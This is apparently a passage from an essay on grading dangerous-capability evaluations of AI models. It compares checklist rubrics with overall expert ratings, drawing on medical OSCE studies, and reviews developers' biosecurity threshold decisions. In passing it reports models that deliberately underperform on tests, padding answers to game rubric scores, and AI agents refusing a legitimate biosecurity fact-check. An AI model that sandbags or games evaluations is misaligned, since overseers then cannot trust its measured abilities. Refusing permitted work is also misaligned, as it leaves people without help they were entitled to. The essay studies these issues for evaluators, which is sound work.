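When no experiment can supply the answer, evaluators have to judge the plan itself, and a rubric breaks that judgment into small questions. This works only if the answers together match what a good expert would conclude about the whole plan. Medical schools faced the same problem decades earlier, because they have to decide which trainees can safely treat patients.

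### Checklists in medical exams

Many medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through short stations, where they question an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure. Traditionally, an examiner ticks off each expected question or action on a checklist. Some examiners also rate the performance as a whole.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared checklists with overall ratings in psychiatry exam stations. Experienced doctors scored significantly lower than trainees on the checklists but significantly higher on the overall ratings. Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, gives the usual explanation, that beginners collect as much information as they can, while experts skip what matters less and focus on the main problem. On a 20-question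 checklist for a patient with headaches, for example, a student who asks 15 of the questions would score 75%, while a doctor who recognises the cause after six would score 30%.

Something similar may have happened to Claude Mythos 5, whose score on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks fell because its shorter answers left out small sub-steps.

Later work suggests that the 1999 result is not the general rule. Wood and Pugh point out that it came mainly from two psychiatry stations. They looked at 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training, and found only one where overall ratings rose with training but checklist scores didn't. In 13 stations, both rose equally. But fourth-year residents are still trainees, so this is better evidence about how scores change as beginners become competent doctors than about experts, who lost points in 1999.

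Mahmoud found a correlation of 0.858 between checklist scores and overall ratings for 71 final-year students. But the same examiner gave both scores at each station, so part of the correlation may reflect that examiner's impression of the student.

Checklist scores can also correlate highly with expert judgment while missing the most important failures. Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, had two trained evaluators watch videos of 34 first-year residents inserting a tube into a large neck vein on a mannequin. The evaluators used a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and an overall rating. The longer checklist had a correlation of 0.60 with the overall rating. But the evaluators judged 13 residents not competent to do the procedure alone, and 11 of them had scored at least 80% on both checklists. Five had seriously breached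 sterile technique, four had let go of the guidewire (which can then slip into the patient's vein), and two had needed more than six attempts.

A higher pass mark would not have solved this. With a pass mark of 90% on the longer checklist, 6 of the 13 would still have passed, and 5 of the 21 competent residents would have failed. Requiring a perfect score would have failed all 13, but also 19 of the 21 competent residents.

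Ma and colleagues used the overall rating as the standard of competence, so the checklists could not have outperformed it. Their evaluators also agreed less about who was competent (a kappa of 0.52) than about checklist totals. But the errors were concrete and visible on video, so the checklists are hard to defend. Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues (2015) got a similar result from 218 videos in *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures*: low checklist scores were good at identifying incompetent residents, but high scores did not rule out incompetence. Their two raters agreed almost perfectly about competence, with kappas from 0.84 to 1.00.

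Defenders of checklists reply that critics are attacking an old design. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe newer checklists that group related actions into larger items and give important items more points. When they rescored a final-year exam with equal weights, the pass rate barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.7%, but eight candidates got a different result, five in one direction and three in the other. Those eight were 3% of all candidates and, by the paper's estimate, about 30% of those near the pass mark. The weights may likewise decide the outcome for an AI model that scores close to an alarm threshold.

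### What AI evaluators have compared

In a RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer biology questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques, which an AI grader then scored with rubrics. In preliminary checks, the AI grader scored answers about as well as human experts did, though Persaud and colleagues say a more rigorous study is needed to confirm this. They also say that their rubric design still has to address clarity and the order of steps. Both are properties of the whole protocol, so a protocol can include every step a rubric checks for and still have two of them in the wrong order.

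The parity between the AI grader and the experts also shows only that a machine can apply the rubric, since both used it. It doesn't show whether the rubric's total is a good overall assessment of the protocol. Most studies of rubric grading have this gap. In FrontierScience, for instance, Wang and colleagues asked that model and human judgments not meaningfully differ "when using the rubric".

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of conversations about health, compares AI graders' and physicians' judgments of whether each criterion was met. Researchers usually report agreement as a balanced F1 score, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 when two graders always agree. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, reports that on 52 shared cases the AI graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against HealthBench's physicians, while the physicians scored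 0.728 against each other. The AI graders came fairly close to the physicians' own level of agreement, which isn't high.

Small disagreements on individual criteria can add up to a large difference in the total score. Two physicians who checked the Japanese version gave the same answer on about three-quarters of the criteria, yet their total scores for a case differed by 23.5 points out of 100 on average. If the disagreements were independent, many would cancel out, and with about 12 equally weighted criteria per case the expected difference would be only about 11 points. Unequal weights probably explain some of the excess. One physician may also have been stricter than the other throughout a case. If so, splitting the judgment into small questions didn't remove that difference.

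*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has far more data. Two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each made 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The benchmark's AI judge scored 0.844 against the first group, mostly residents, and 0.808 against the second, mostly senior physicians. This is strong evidence that an AI judge can apply criteria at scale, but the comparison again covers decisions on single criteria rather than whole answers.

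*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether an AI agent can replicate published AI research, takes decomposition furthest. Its rubrics split the work into thousands of parts, and a judge model marks each part 0 or 1. Two research engineers draft each rubric, and one of the replicated paper's authors checks and corrects it. Each rubric takes many tens of hours to produce.

A hazard assessment can't easily copy this. Researchers who have published an experiment know which details made it work, but nobody has that knowledge of an untested plan. PaperBench's judge also grades each part separately. It is given neighbouring requirements in the rubric, but when a submission is too large, it reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant. If two files are each correct but don't work together, the judge might not read both.

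RAND's second study comes closest to directly comparing scoring by parts with scoring as a whole. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using an AI model as a grader. One method gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single score. Another used a model to split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. Dev and colleagues tried both on 235 school essays, which experts had given overall scores from 1 to 6, and on 596 replies to harmful requests, where three people had judged whether the model complied. The table gives the average distance from the human score as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

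| AI grader | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, split rubric | Replies, whole rubric | Replies, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 38.7% |

Splitting the rubric increased the error in all ten comparisons, though only negligibly for GPT-4.1 on the essays. The essays are a fairer test than the harmful requests, because whether a model complied with a request is close to a yes-or-no question, which left little to split. The large errors on the harmful requests are therefore less surprising than they seem.

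These results count against careless decomposition more than against rubrics in general. OpenAI's o4-mini split the criteria into sub-criteria, and the human who reviewed them changed nothing. Dev and colleagues then tuned the weights on artificial examples. Specialists who spend tens of hours on a rubric should do better. The graders were also older models.

Specialists had already written lists of 1 to 22 items for marking answers to RAND's biology questions, and Dev and colleagues had the graders mark one item at a time. This reduced the error for the three smaller graders (from 26.3% to 15.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) but increased it slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They caution that these differences may be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that only the weaker graders lose track of items in long lists.

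### Four ways the parts can mislead

A rubric can fail a sound plan that uses a method its writers did not foresee. The student with the glowing bacteria doesn't have to use cutting enzymes. Another common method gives the gene and the ring matching ends, which a mixture of enzymes then joins. If 4 of a rubric's 10 points are for choosing and using cutting enzymes, a sound plan based on matching ends gets at most 6 points and fails if the pass mark is 7.

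Rubric authors can add alternative criteria, so that a plan earns the four points by either method. They can also describe what a step must achieve instead of how, as in "the plan ensures that the gene goes into the ring the right way round". The second solution covers methods that nobody thought of, but it needs a grader who can tell whether an unfamiliar method would work. That brings back some of the expert judgment the rubric was supposed to replace, at least for unusual plans. A practical compromise is to let any grader mark a step as "achieved some other way" and send those cases to a specialist.

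**Steps can be correct individually but incompatible.** A plan might use a ring that carries resistance to ampicillin and grow the bacteria on plates containing kanamycin, a different antibiotic. The plan meets the criteria for including a resistance gene and for putting an antibiotic in the plates, but the kanamycin would kill all the bacteria. Correct steps can also fail in the wrong order. Heating the mixture to switch off the joining enzyme is sensible, but if the student does it before adding the gene, the enzyme can't join the gene to the ring.

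The remedy is a gate, a requirement the plan must meet to pass. Here, the antibiotic on the plates must match the resistance gene on the plasmid. But a plan with twenty steps has 190 pairs of steps that could conflict, and no one will write a criterion for each pair, so someone has to know which pairs tend to conflict. For the rest, a grader could trace the materials through the plan from start to finish and check that each step has what it needs.

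In Ma and colleagues' study, sterile technique and control of the guidewire were each one of 21 items on the longer checklist, so failing either lowered a resident's score by less than 5 percentage points. Gates on those two items could have caught 9 of the 11 residents who wrongly passed. The other two, who needed more than six attempts, would still have passed because neither checklist counted attempts. The evaluators also agreed only moderately on the two crucial items, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.64, although they agreed perfectly on ten of the others. A gate makes the result depend heavily on one decision, so more than one person should check that decision.

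Rubrics can reward length and coverage. A model that suggests a dozen ways to get more glowing colonies earns full marks if they include the rubric's three. A shorter answer with only the two best changes scores lower but may help more. AI graders can make this worse, since Dev and colleagues list length among such graders' known biases.

Candidates also adapt to how they are scored. Mahmoud describes a study in which medical students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on the overall rating. They asked many narrow questions, while students who expected an overall rating asked more open ones. A developer that trains a model on rubric scores could similarly raise those scores without making the model's help correspondingly more useful.

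Must-not-have items guard against wrong suggestions, such as doubling the antibiotic to get more glow, but a model can still pad its answer with harmless suggestions that no item prohibits. Asking for only the two best changes limits padding more directly. Another option is to drop items that mainly reward thoroughness. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical examinations, which found that scores generalised better when checklists contained only items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses. For the student's failed experiment, such an item might be a control that separates a re-closed ring from an uncut one.

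A rubric can omit a necessary step. Most bacteria don't readily take up DNA, so the student needs cells treated to take it up. A rubric author whose laboratory always has these cells in the freezer may not think to list them. A plan that uses untreated bacteria could then meet every criterion and still produce no colonies.

Medical specialists have also omitted steps at least as basic from their checklists. The systematic review *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies* found that many checklists did not cover important safety steps such as handwashing. Ma and colleagues reported that 30–50% of checklists had gaps in infection control and safety.

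Neither extra items nor gates can guard against a step that the rubric's writers forgot. An overall expert rating, kept beside the rubric score, can help. The expert reads the whole plan and says whether it would work, ideally before seeing the rubric score. If a plan scores 95% on the rubric but the expert says it would fail, someone should find out why. Sometimes the expert will have noticed the untreated bacteria, and the writers can add an item. At other times the expert will be wrong, because of haste or prejudice against an unfamiliar method.

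### Setting a threshold from overall ratings

Overall ratings can also be used to set a pass mark for rubric scores. In the exam that Homer and colleagues studied, examiners fill in a checklist and separately grade each performance from 0 (fail) through 1 (borderline) to 4 (excellent). The school then fits a straight line to the checklist scores and grades, and uses the checklist score that corresponds to "borderline" as the pass mark for that station.

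Evaluators could set an alarm threshold in the same way. Suppose experts grade 40 cloning plans on the same scale, and the line that best fits the results is:

rubric score = 55 + 10 × overall grade

A borderline plan has a grade of 1, so the threshold would be 65%. This is easier to defend than a round number a developer picked in advance, because it comes from experts' grades of actual plans.

The same data would test the assumption behind this approach, that rubric scores track the experts' overall grades. If the overall grades accounted for 80% of the variation in rubric scores (an R² of 0.8), the rubric would be a reasonable stand-in for the experts. If they accounted for only 25%, a threshold of 65% would mean very little. Evaluators should also look at the plans that fall far from the fitted line, since there could be a few dangerous exceptions even with a high R², as there might have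 been among Ma and colleagues' residents.

This requires expert time, but a panel could rate just a sample of each new model's plans and leave the rest to be scored with the rubric. The sample has to come from the new model because a line that fits older models' plans may not fit plans that are shorter or fail in different ways.

### The limit of the authors' knowledge

A rubric lets people grade work they couldn't have assessed without it. Dev and colleagues gave RAND's biology rubric to three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology. Each graded 48 answers in about four hours. Their scores differed from those of doctoral-level biologists by an average of 19% of the scale, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1. The assistants never graded without the rubric, so the study didn't measure how much it helped, but they would probably have done worse without it.

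All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and now very old model. The test therefore shows that a rubric helps weaker graders assess weak answers. Those answers probably contained nothing that surprised the specialists who wrote the criteria.

A rubric can undervalue a plan that goes beyond its writers' knowledge. If the plan contains every listed step plus an improvement that no one has thought of before, it gets full marks, the same as a plan that is merely complete. If the improvement makes three listed steps unnecessary, the plan loses points. An expert's overall rating can correct this only if the expert understands the improvement, so the grading ceiling applies to both the rubric's writers and the expert. Choosing different people for the two jobs at least makes it less likely that both will miss the same thing.

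It is hard to rewrite a rubric so that it rewards expertise. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, tried to find out what a better checklist should contain. They filmed 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents and 14 family doctors interviewing simulated patients, and classified everything the interviewers said. The experts' interviews seemed to follow characteristic patterns, but only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. Hodges and colleagues concluded that the patterns were too subtle to count and classify. Evaluators trying to write criteria for plans better than any specialist's would have a harder task, because they couldn't compare known experts with beginners. They would have only the model's own plans to study, and no reliable way to tell which were better.

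## Which kind of evidence can carry a safety decision?

A supervisor deciding whether the cloning student can work alone might start with a written quiz. If the student doesn't know what the joining enzyme does, they aren't ready. Full marks would be much less informative, because plenty of people pass the quiz and then fail at the bench. If the student made a plate of glowing colonies without help, that would settle the question, but a plate with no glow would leave it open, since competent people have failed experiments too.

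Fixed-answer tests are better for ruling out a dangerous ability, which means concluding from a low score that a model lacks it. These tests can cover knowledge that any dangerous model would need, and a model without that knowledge is unlikely to get someone through the whole task. Open-ended tasks are better for ruling in an ability, which means concluding from a high score that the model has it, because a model is unlikely to produce a complete, sound plan by luck. A bad plan is harder to interpret because the cause may be the model, the person using it, the time limit or the grader.

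### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose evaluators put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20%. They have a test that 90% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones would pass, where passing means showing the ability. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Out of 1,000 such models:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
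| Pass | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| Fail | 20 | 480 | 4% |

A fail cuts the chance of danger to a fifth of what it was, while a pass doesn't even double it.

Suppose models have improved until 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones pass. A model that passes then has about a 21% chance of being dangerous, so evaluators have learned almost nothing from the pass. A fail would still be informative, but only 42 of the 1,000 models would fail. Evaluators can recover some information by looking at the hardest tasks separately. In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a harder group still does. They also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks.

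An open-ended task might show the opposite pattern. If 30% of dangerous models and only 1% of harmless ones can produce a plan that experts accept, acceptance raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 88%, while rejection lowers it only to 15%.

Evaluators can't measure these pass rates directly because they have no collection of models known to be dangerous. They could at least test their graders on a harmless task by hiding a few plans written by specialists among the model's. If the graders reject many of the specialists' plans, their rejection of the model's plans is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

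A rule-out also depends on the model having shown its full ability. Suppose that a third of the dangerous models that could pass the first test fail it because testers prompted them badly or the models held back. Then 80 dangerous models fail alongside the 480 harmless ones, and a fail leaves a 14% chance of danger instead of 4%. If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, two fails, each as informative as the fail in the table, would bring the chance below 1%. But a model that deliberately underperforms on one set of questions will probably do the same on the next.

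How low the chance has to be depends on the cost of each mistake. SecureBio stresses that wrongly ruling out a biological danger costs far more than a false alarm. If it costs L times as much, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger, p, satisfies:

p > 1 / (1 + L)

With L = 10, the limit is about 9%, so a 4% chance after a fail would justify going without the extra safeguards, but a 14% chance would not. With L = 100, the limit is about 1%, so even a 4% chance would be too high.

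False alarms do cause problems, mainly for people doing legitimate work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner ended up checking the review by hand.

### Anthropic's decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require them. Its evidence included question sets such as LAB-Bench, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. These results did not establish that the model had reached that level, but with a large L, adding the safeguards was the right response to an ambiguous result. Later that year, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* still had a separate section of rule-out evaluations for the next level up.

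Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. It still has to say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now puts less weight on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on an overall assessment of risk. It calls the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2.

Anthropic does not claim to know whether its models have crossed CB-1. In April 2026, it wrote that confidence on this question was hard to reach for Claude Mythos Preview, and it applied the safeguards anyway. The fixed-answer tests could hardly have shown that the model was below the threshold, because it scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the virologists. Because new frontier models now get these safeguards by default, Anthropic has prioritized improving its tests for CB-2 over those for CB-1.

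This makes the decision depend less on the tests and more on whether the safeguards work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Reading the test results cautiously did not provide protection in those conversations.

For CB-2, Anthropic has concluded each time that the model stayed below the threshold, but on different evidence:

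| Model | Main evidence on CB-2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Expert red-teaming and an uplift trial in which people wrote complete plans |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Automated tests and a comparison with Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | A comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Weaknesses that experts and other users found |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had set two thresholds for the experts' uplift ratings, which ran from 0 to 4. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a sign of plausible CB-2 ability. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. In the uplift trial, ten biologists with PhDs each had up to 16 hours to write a plan with the model's help. A single plan that graders judged both credible and substantially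 improved by the model would have counted as notable, but they found none.

Anthropic relied mostly on automated tests to assess Claude Opus 4.8. It ran no red-teaming or uplift trials because it considered the model less capable than Mythos Preview, which its experts had already examined. This is a sensible way to combine the formats when expert time is scarce. If experts have ruled out danger for one model, and a second model is weaker in every relevant respect, the first result covers both. But the tests must still be able to distinguish the two models' capabilities, and being weaker in every relevant respect is a demanding condition. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological tests.

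On the dual-use DNA task, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten targets and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed this mainly to a scoring program that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. That may well be true, but then the task can't show that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview either.

The second result came from a test that Anthropic runs with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. A model gets a small set of unpublished measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the values for other sequences and designs new ones. Opus 4.8 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at ranking all the sequences (correlations of 0.786 and 0.768). Anthropic argued that someone designing sequences would make only the most promising ones. Among the top 5%, Opus 4.8's rankings were no better than chance (−0.029), while Mythos Preview's correlation was 0.214. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic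 added this measure in the same system card where it used the measure to explain Opus 4.8's higher score. Better support comes from nine general life-science tests, where Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven.

By September, the automated tests could no longer do much to rule out CB-2 ability. On the RNA test, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. One of the model's eight prediction attempts beat the best person. Anthropic called its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and based its decision on weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misreported what papers had found, and planned experiments that ignored limits on space and staff.

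So the rule-out now depends on open-ended evidence, which is less suited to it than fixed-answer tests are. Specific weaknesses are stronger evidence than a bare rejection because a reader can ask whether each one would stop a determined team. There is also some support from outside biology. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research and found it especially strong at tasks with a clear measure of success and below expert level at those needing the most judgment. High scores on automated tests may therefore overstate what the model can do in open-ended work.

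But the evidence that mattered most may understate the model's ability. The red-teamers used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the released model's, which it says modestly lowers its confidence. The RNA test may also have understated the model's ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* compares the human participants' likely pay with the price of the model's computation and estimates that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The model improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, twice the computation allowance and eight earlier attempts to learn from.

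Anthropic restricted access to dual-use biology more tightly for Mythos 5 and 5.1 than for weaker models, even though it had not applied the CB-2 label to either. This reduces the likely harm if it was wrong to rule out CB-2.

### Other developers' rules

OpenAI reasoned the same way when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra's cyber abilities. In biology, it combines fixed-answer tests for the High level with newer, exploratory work on original threats, including the pilot exercise with two pandemic experts. As at Anthropic, open-ended work matters most for the higher threshold, where question sets are hardest to write.

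Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds a margin into the tests by setting alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger a response before a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels". In the example above, a lower pass mark might let 98% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass. A model that failed would then have about a 1% chance of being dangerous instead of 4%, but for every 1,000 models tested, 480 harmless ones would raise an alert, up from 320.

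Meta used a comparative rule in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), justifying the release of an open-weight coding model on the grounds that it added little to the risk from open models already available. Meta compared it with three of them, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and found that it performed at or below their level in biology and cybersecurity. On the cyber questions in WMDP, for instance, it scored 63.6%, while the other three scored between 61.4% and 70.5%.

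Fixed-answer tests suit this rule because all the models can answer the same questions under similar conditions. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which score is dangerous. But it can't show that the existing models are safe, and if one of them is already dangerous, the rule allows another like it. Meta also didn't retrain the model to bring out harmful abilities, which someone who downloads an open-weight model could do. Skipping this step for every model makes the comparison more even, but retraining might strengthen harmful abilities more in some models than in others.

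### Which result would have changed the decision?

Mowshowitz accepts the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, which raises the question of which scores would have changed the decision. In April, Anthropic answered that question for one kind of evidence by publishing a rule that a third of the experts had to give a 4. Even that rule is unreliable with a small panel. If a third of all qualified experts would give the model a 4, a random panel of 12 would still produce fewer than the required four 4s about 39% of the time.

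Anthropic doesn't treat its other published marks as triggers, only as signs of notable ability to weigh with everything else.

The threshold has also changed. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic had admitted in April that many models already met a very literal reading of "significantly help", since they made such teams more productive. The new wording covers models that can replace the scarce specialists now needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic called this a clarification of what it had always meant. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls it a weakening, because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and other kinds of help no longer count.

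Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to meet on the kind of help that counts. A model that greatly speeds up a team that already has its specialists would not cross it, and in May Anthropic was still uncertain how much its models could speed up such teams. But "strictly harder" goes slightly too far, because the new version includes weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19, while the old one required far worse. The change is too large to call a "clarification", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it as an updated threshold.

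Anthropic gives several reasons for relying on overall judgment. Its models have saturated many of its most concrete tests, so it has to rely on less certain evidence. It also thinks short automated tests can miss the danger from a model that makes all biological research more productive. And once the safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the trigger were fixed, a company could train its models to stay just below it.

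These are good reasons not to base a decision on one score, but they don't explain why a developer can't say beforehand what combination of results would change its mind. Anthropic itself lists its growing dependence on subjective judgments among the warning signs that keeping risks low could become difficult.

Turner's review raises a more basic problem, which affects both formats: how far the results of biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, including at Signature Science, which helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks. A rough estimate of the added risk needs at least four quantities:

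added harm = attempts × share who get the model's help × added chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 20 groups attempt something harmful over a decade, and a model's help would raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If all of them get that help, the model adds 0.4 expected successes. If safeguards stop 95% of them from getting it, the model adds 0.02. A capability test, whatever its format, mainly informs the estimate of a group's chance of success with the model's help, here 3%, and most tests measure that only indirectly. The number of attempts has to be estimated from intelligence reports and history, and nobody knows it well.

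This supports Anthropic's case for assessing overall risk instead of capability alone. But it also means readers need to see the assumptions about attackers and safeguards, because these can change the risk estimate by a factor of 20 even if the test scores stay the same.

### What outsiders need to see

McCaslin and colleagues developed the STREAM reporting standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and give an example question with a model's response. They should also report how many questions the test has, which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. Without the last three details, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks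 the ability or the test failed to reveal it.

The remaining requirements depend on who scores the answers. If an AI model grades them, the developer should name it, describe any changes made to it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other AI graders. If experts grade them, the developer should describe the panel and its methods. Readers have to rely more on that description than they would with a fixed-answer test, which outsiders with access can rerun.

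STREAM also covers the step from results to decision. Developers should say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they committed to that in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were any notable disagreements. For the cloning task, a commitment might read: "We will conclude that the model can replace a specialist if beginners write ten plans with its help and graders who don't know the plans' source accept at least three." This commitment would answer Mowshowitz's question before the test began.

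OpenAI promised something close to this in 2025, when it committed, in a passage McCaslin and colleagues quote, to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasoning for each release decision. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can follow it fully and still run a poor test. Where details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

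The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. Companies can choose among methods such as question sets, task-based tests, red-teaming and uplift studies, but they must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected abilities. Evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and testers must try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, while guarding against models that deliberately underperform. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company can't find qualified ones.

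Anthropic includes the Code in its compliance framework and says it uses outside testers. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision objected to the lack of outside checks on it. They suggest that an assessor could at least read all the unpublished evidence, question the company and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 for its tests on AI research, and an assessor who only had to read the experts' ratings and question the company about them might not need much longer.
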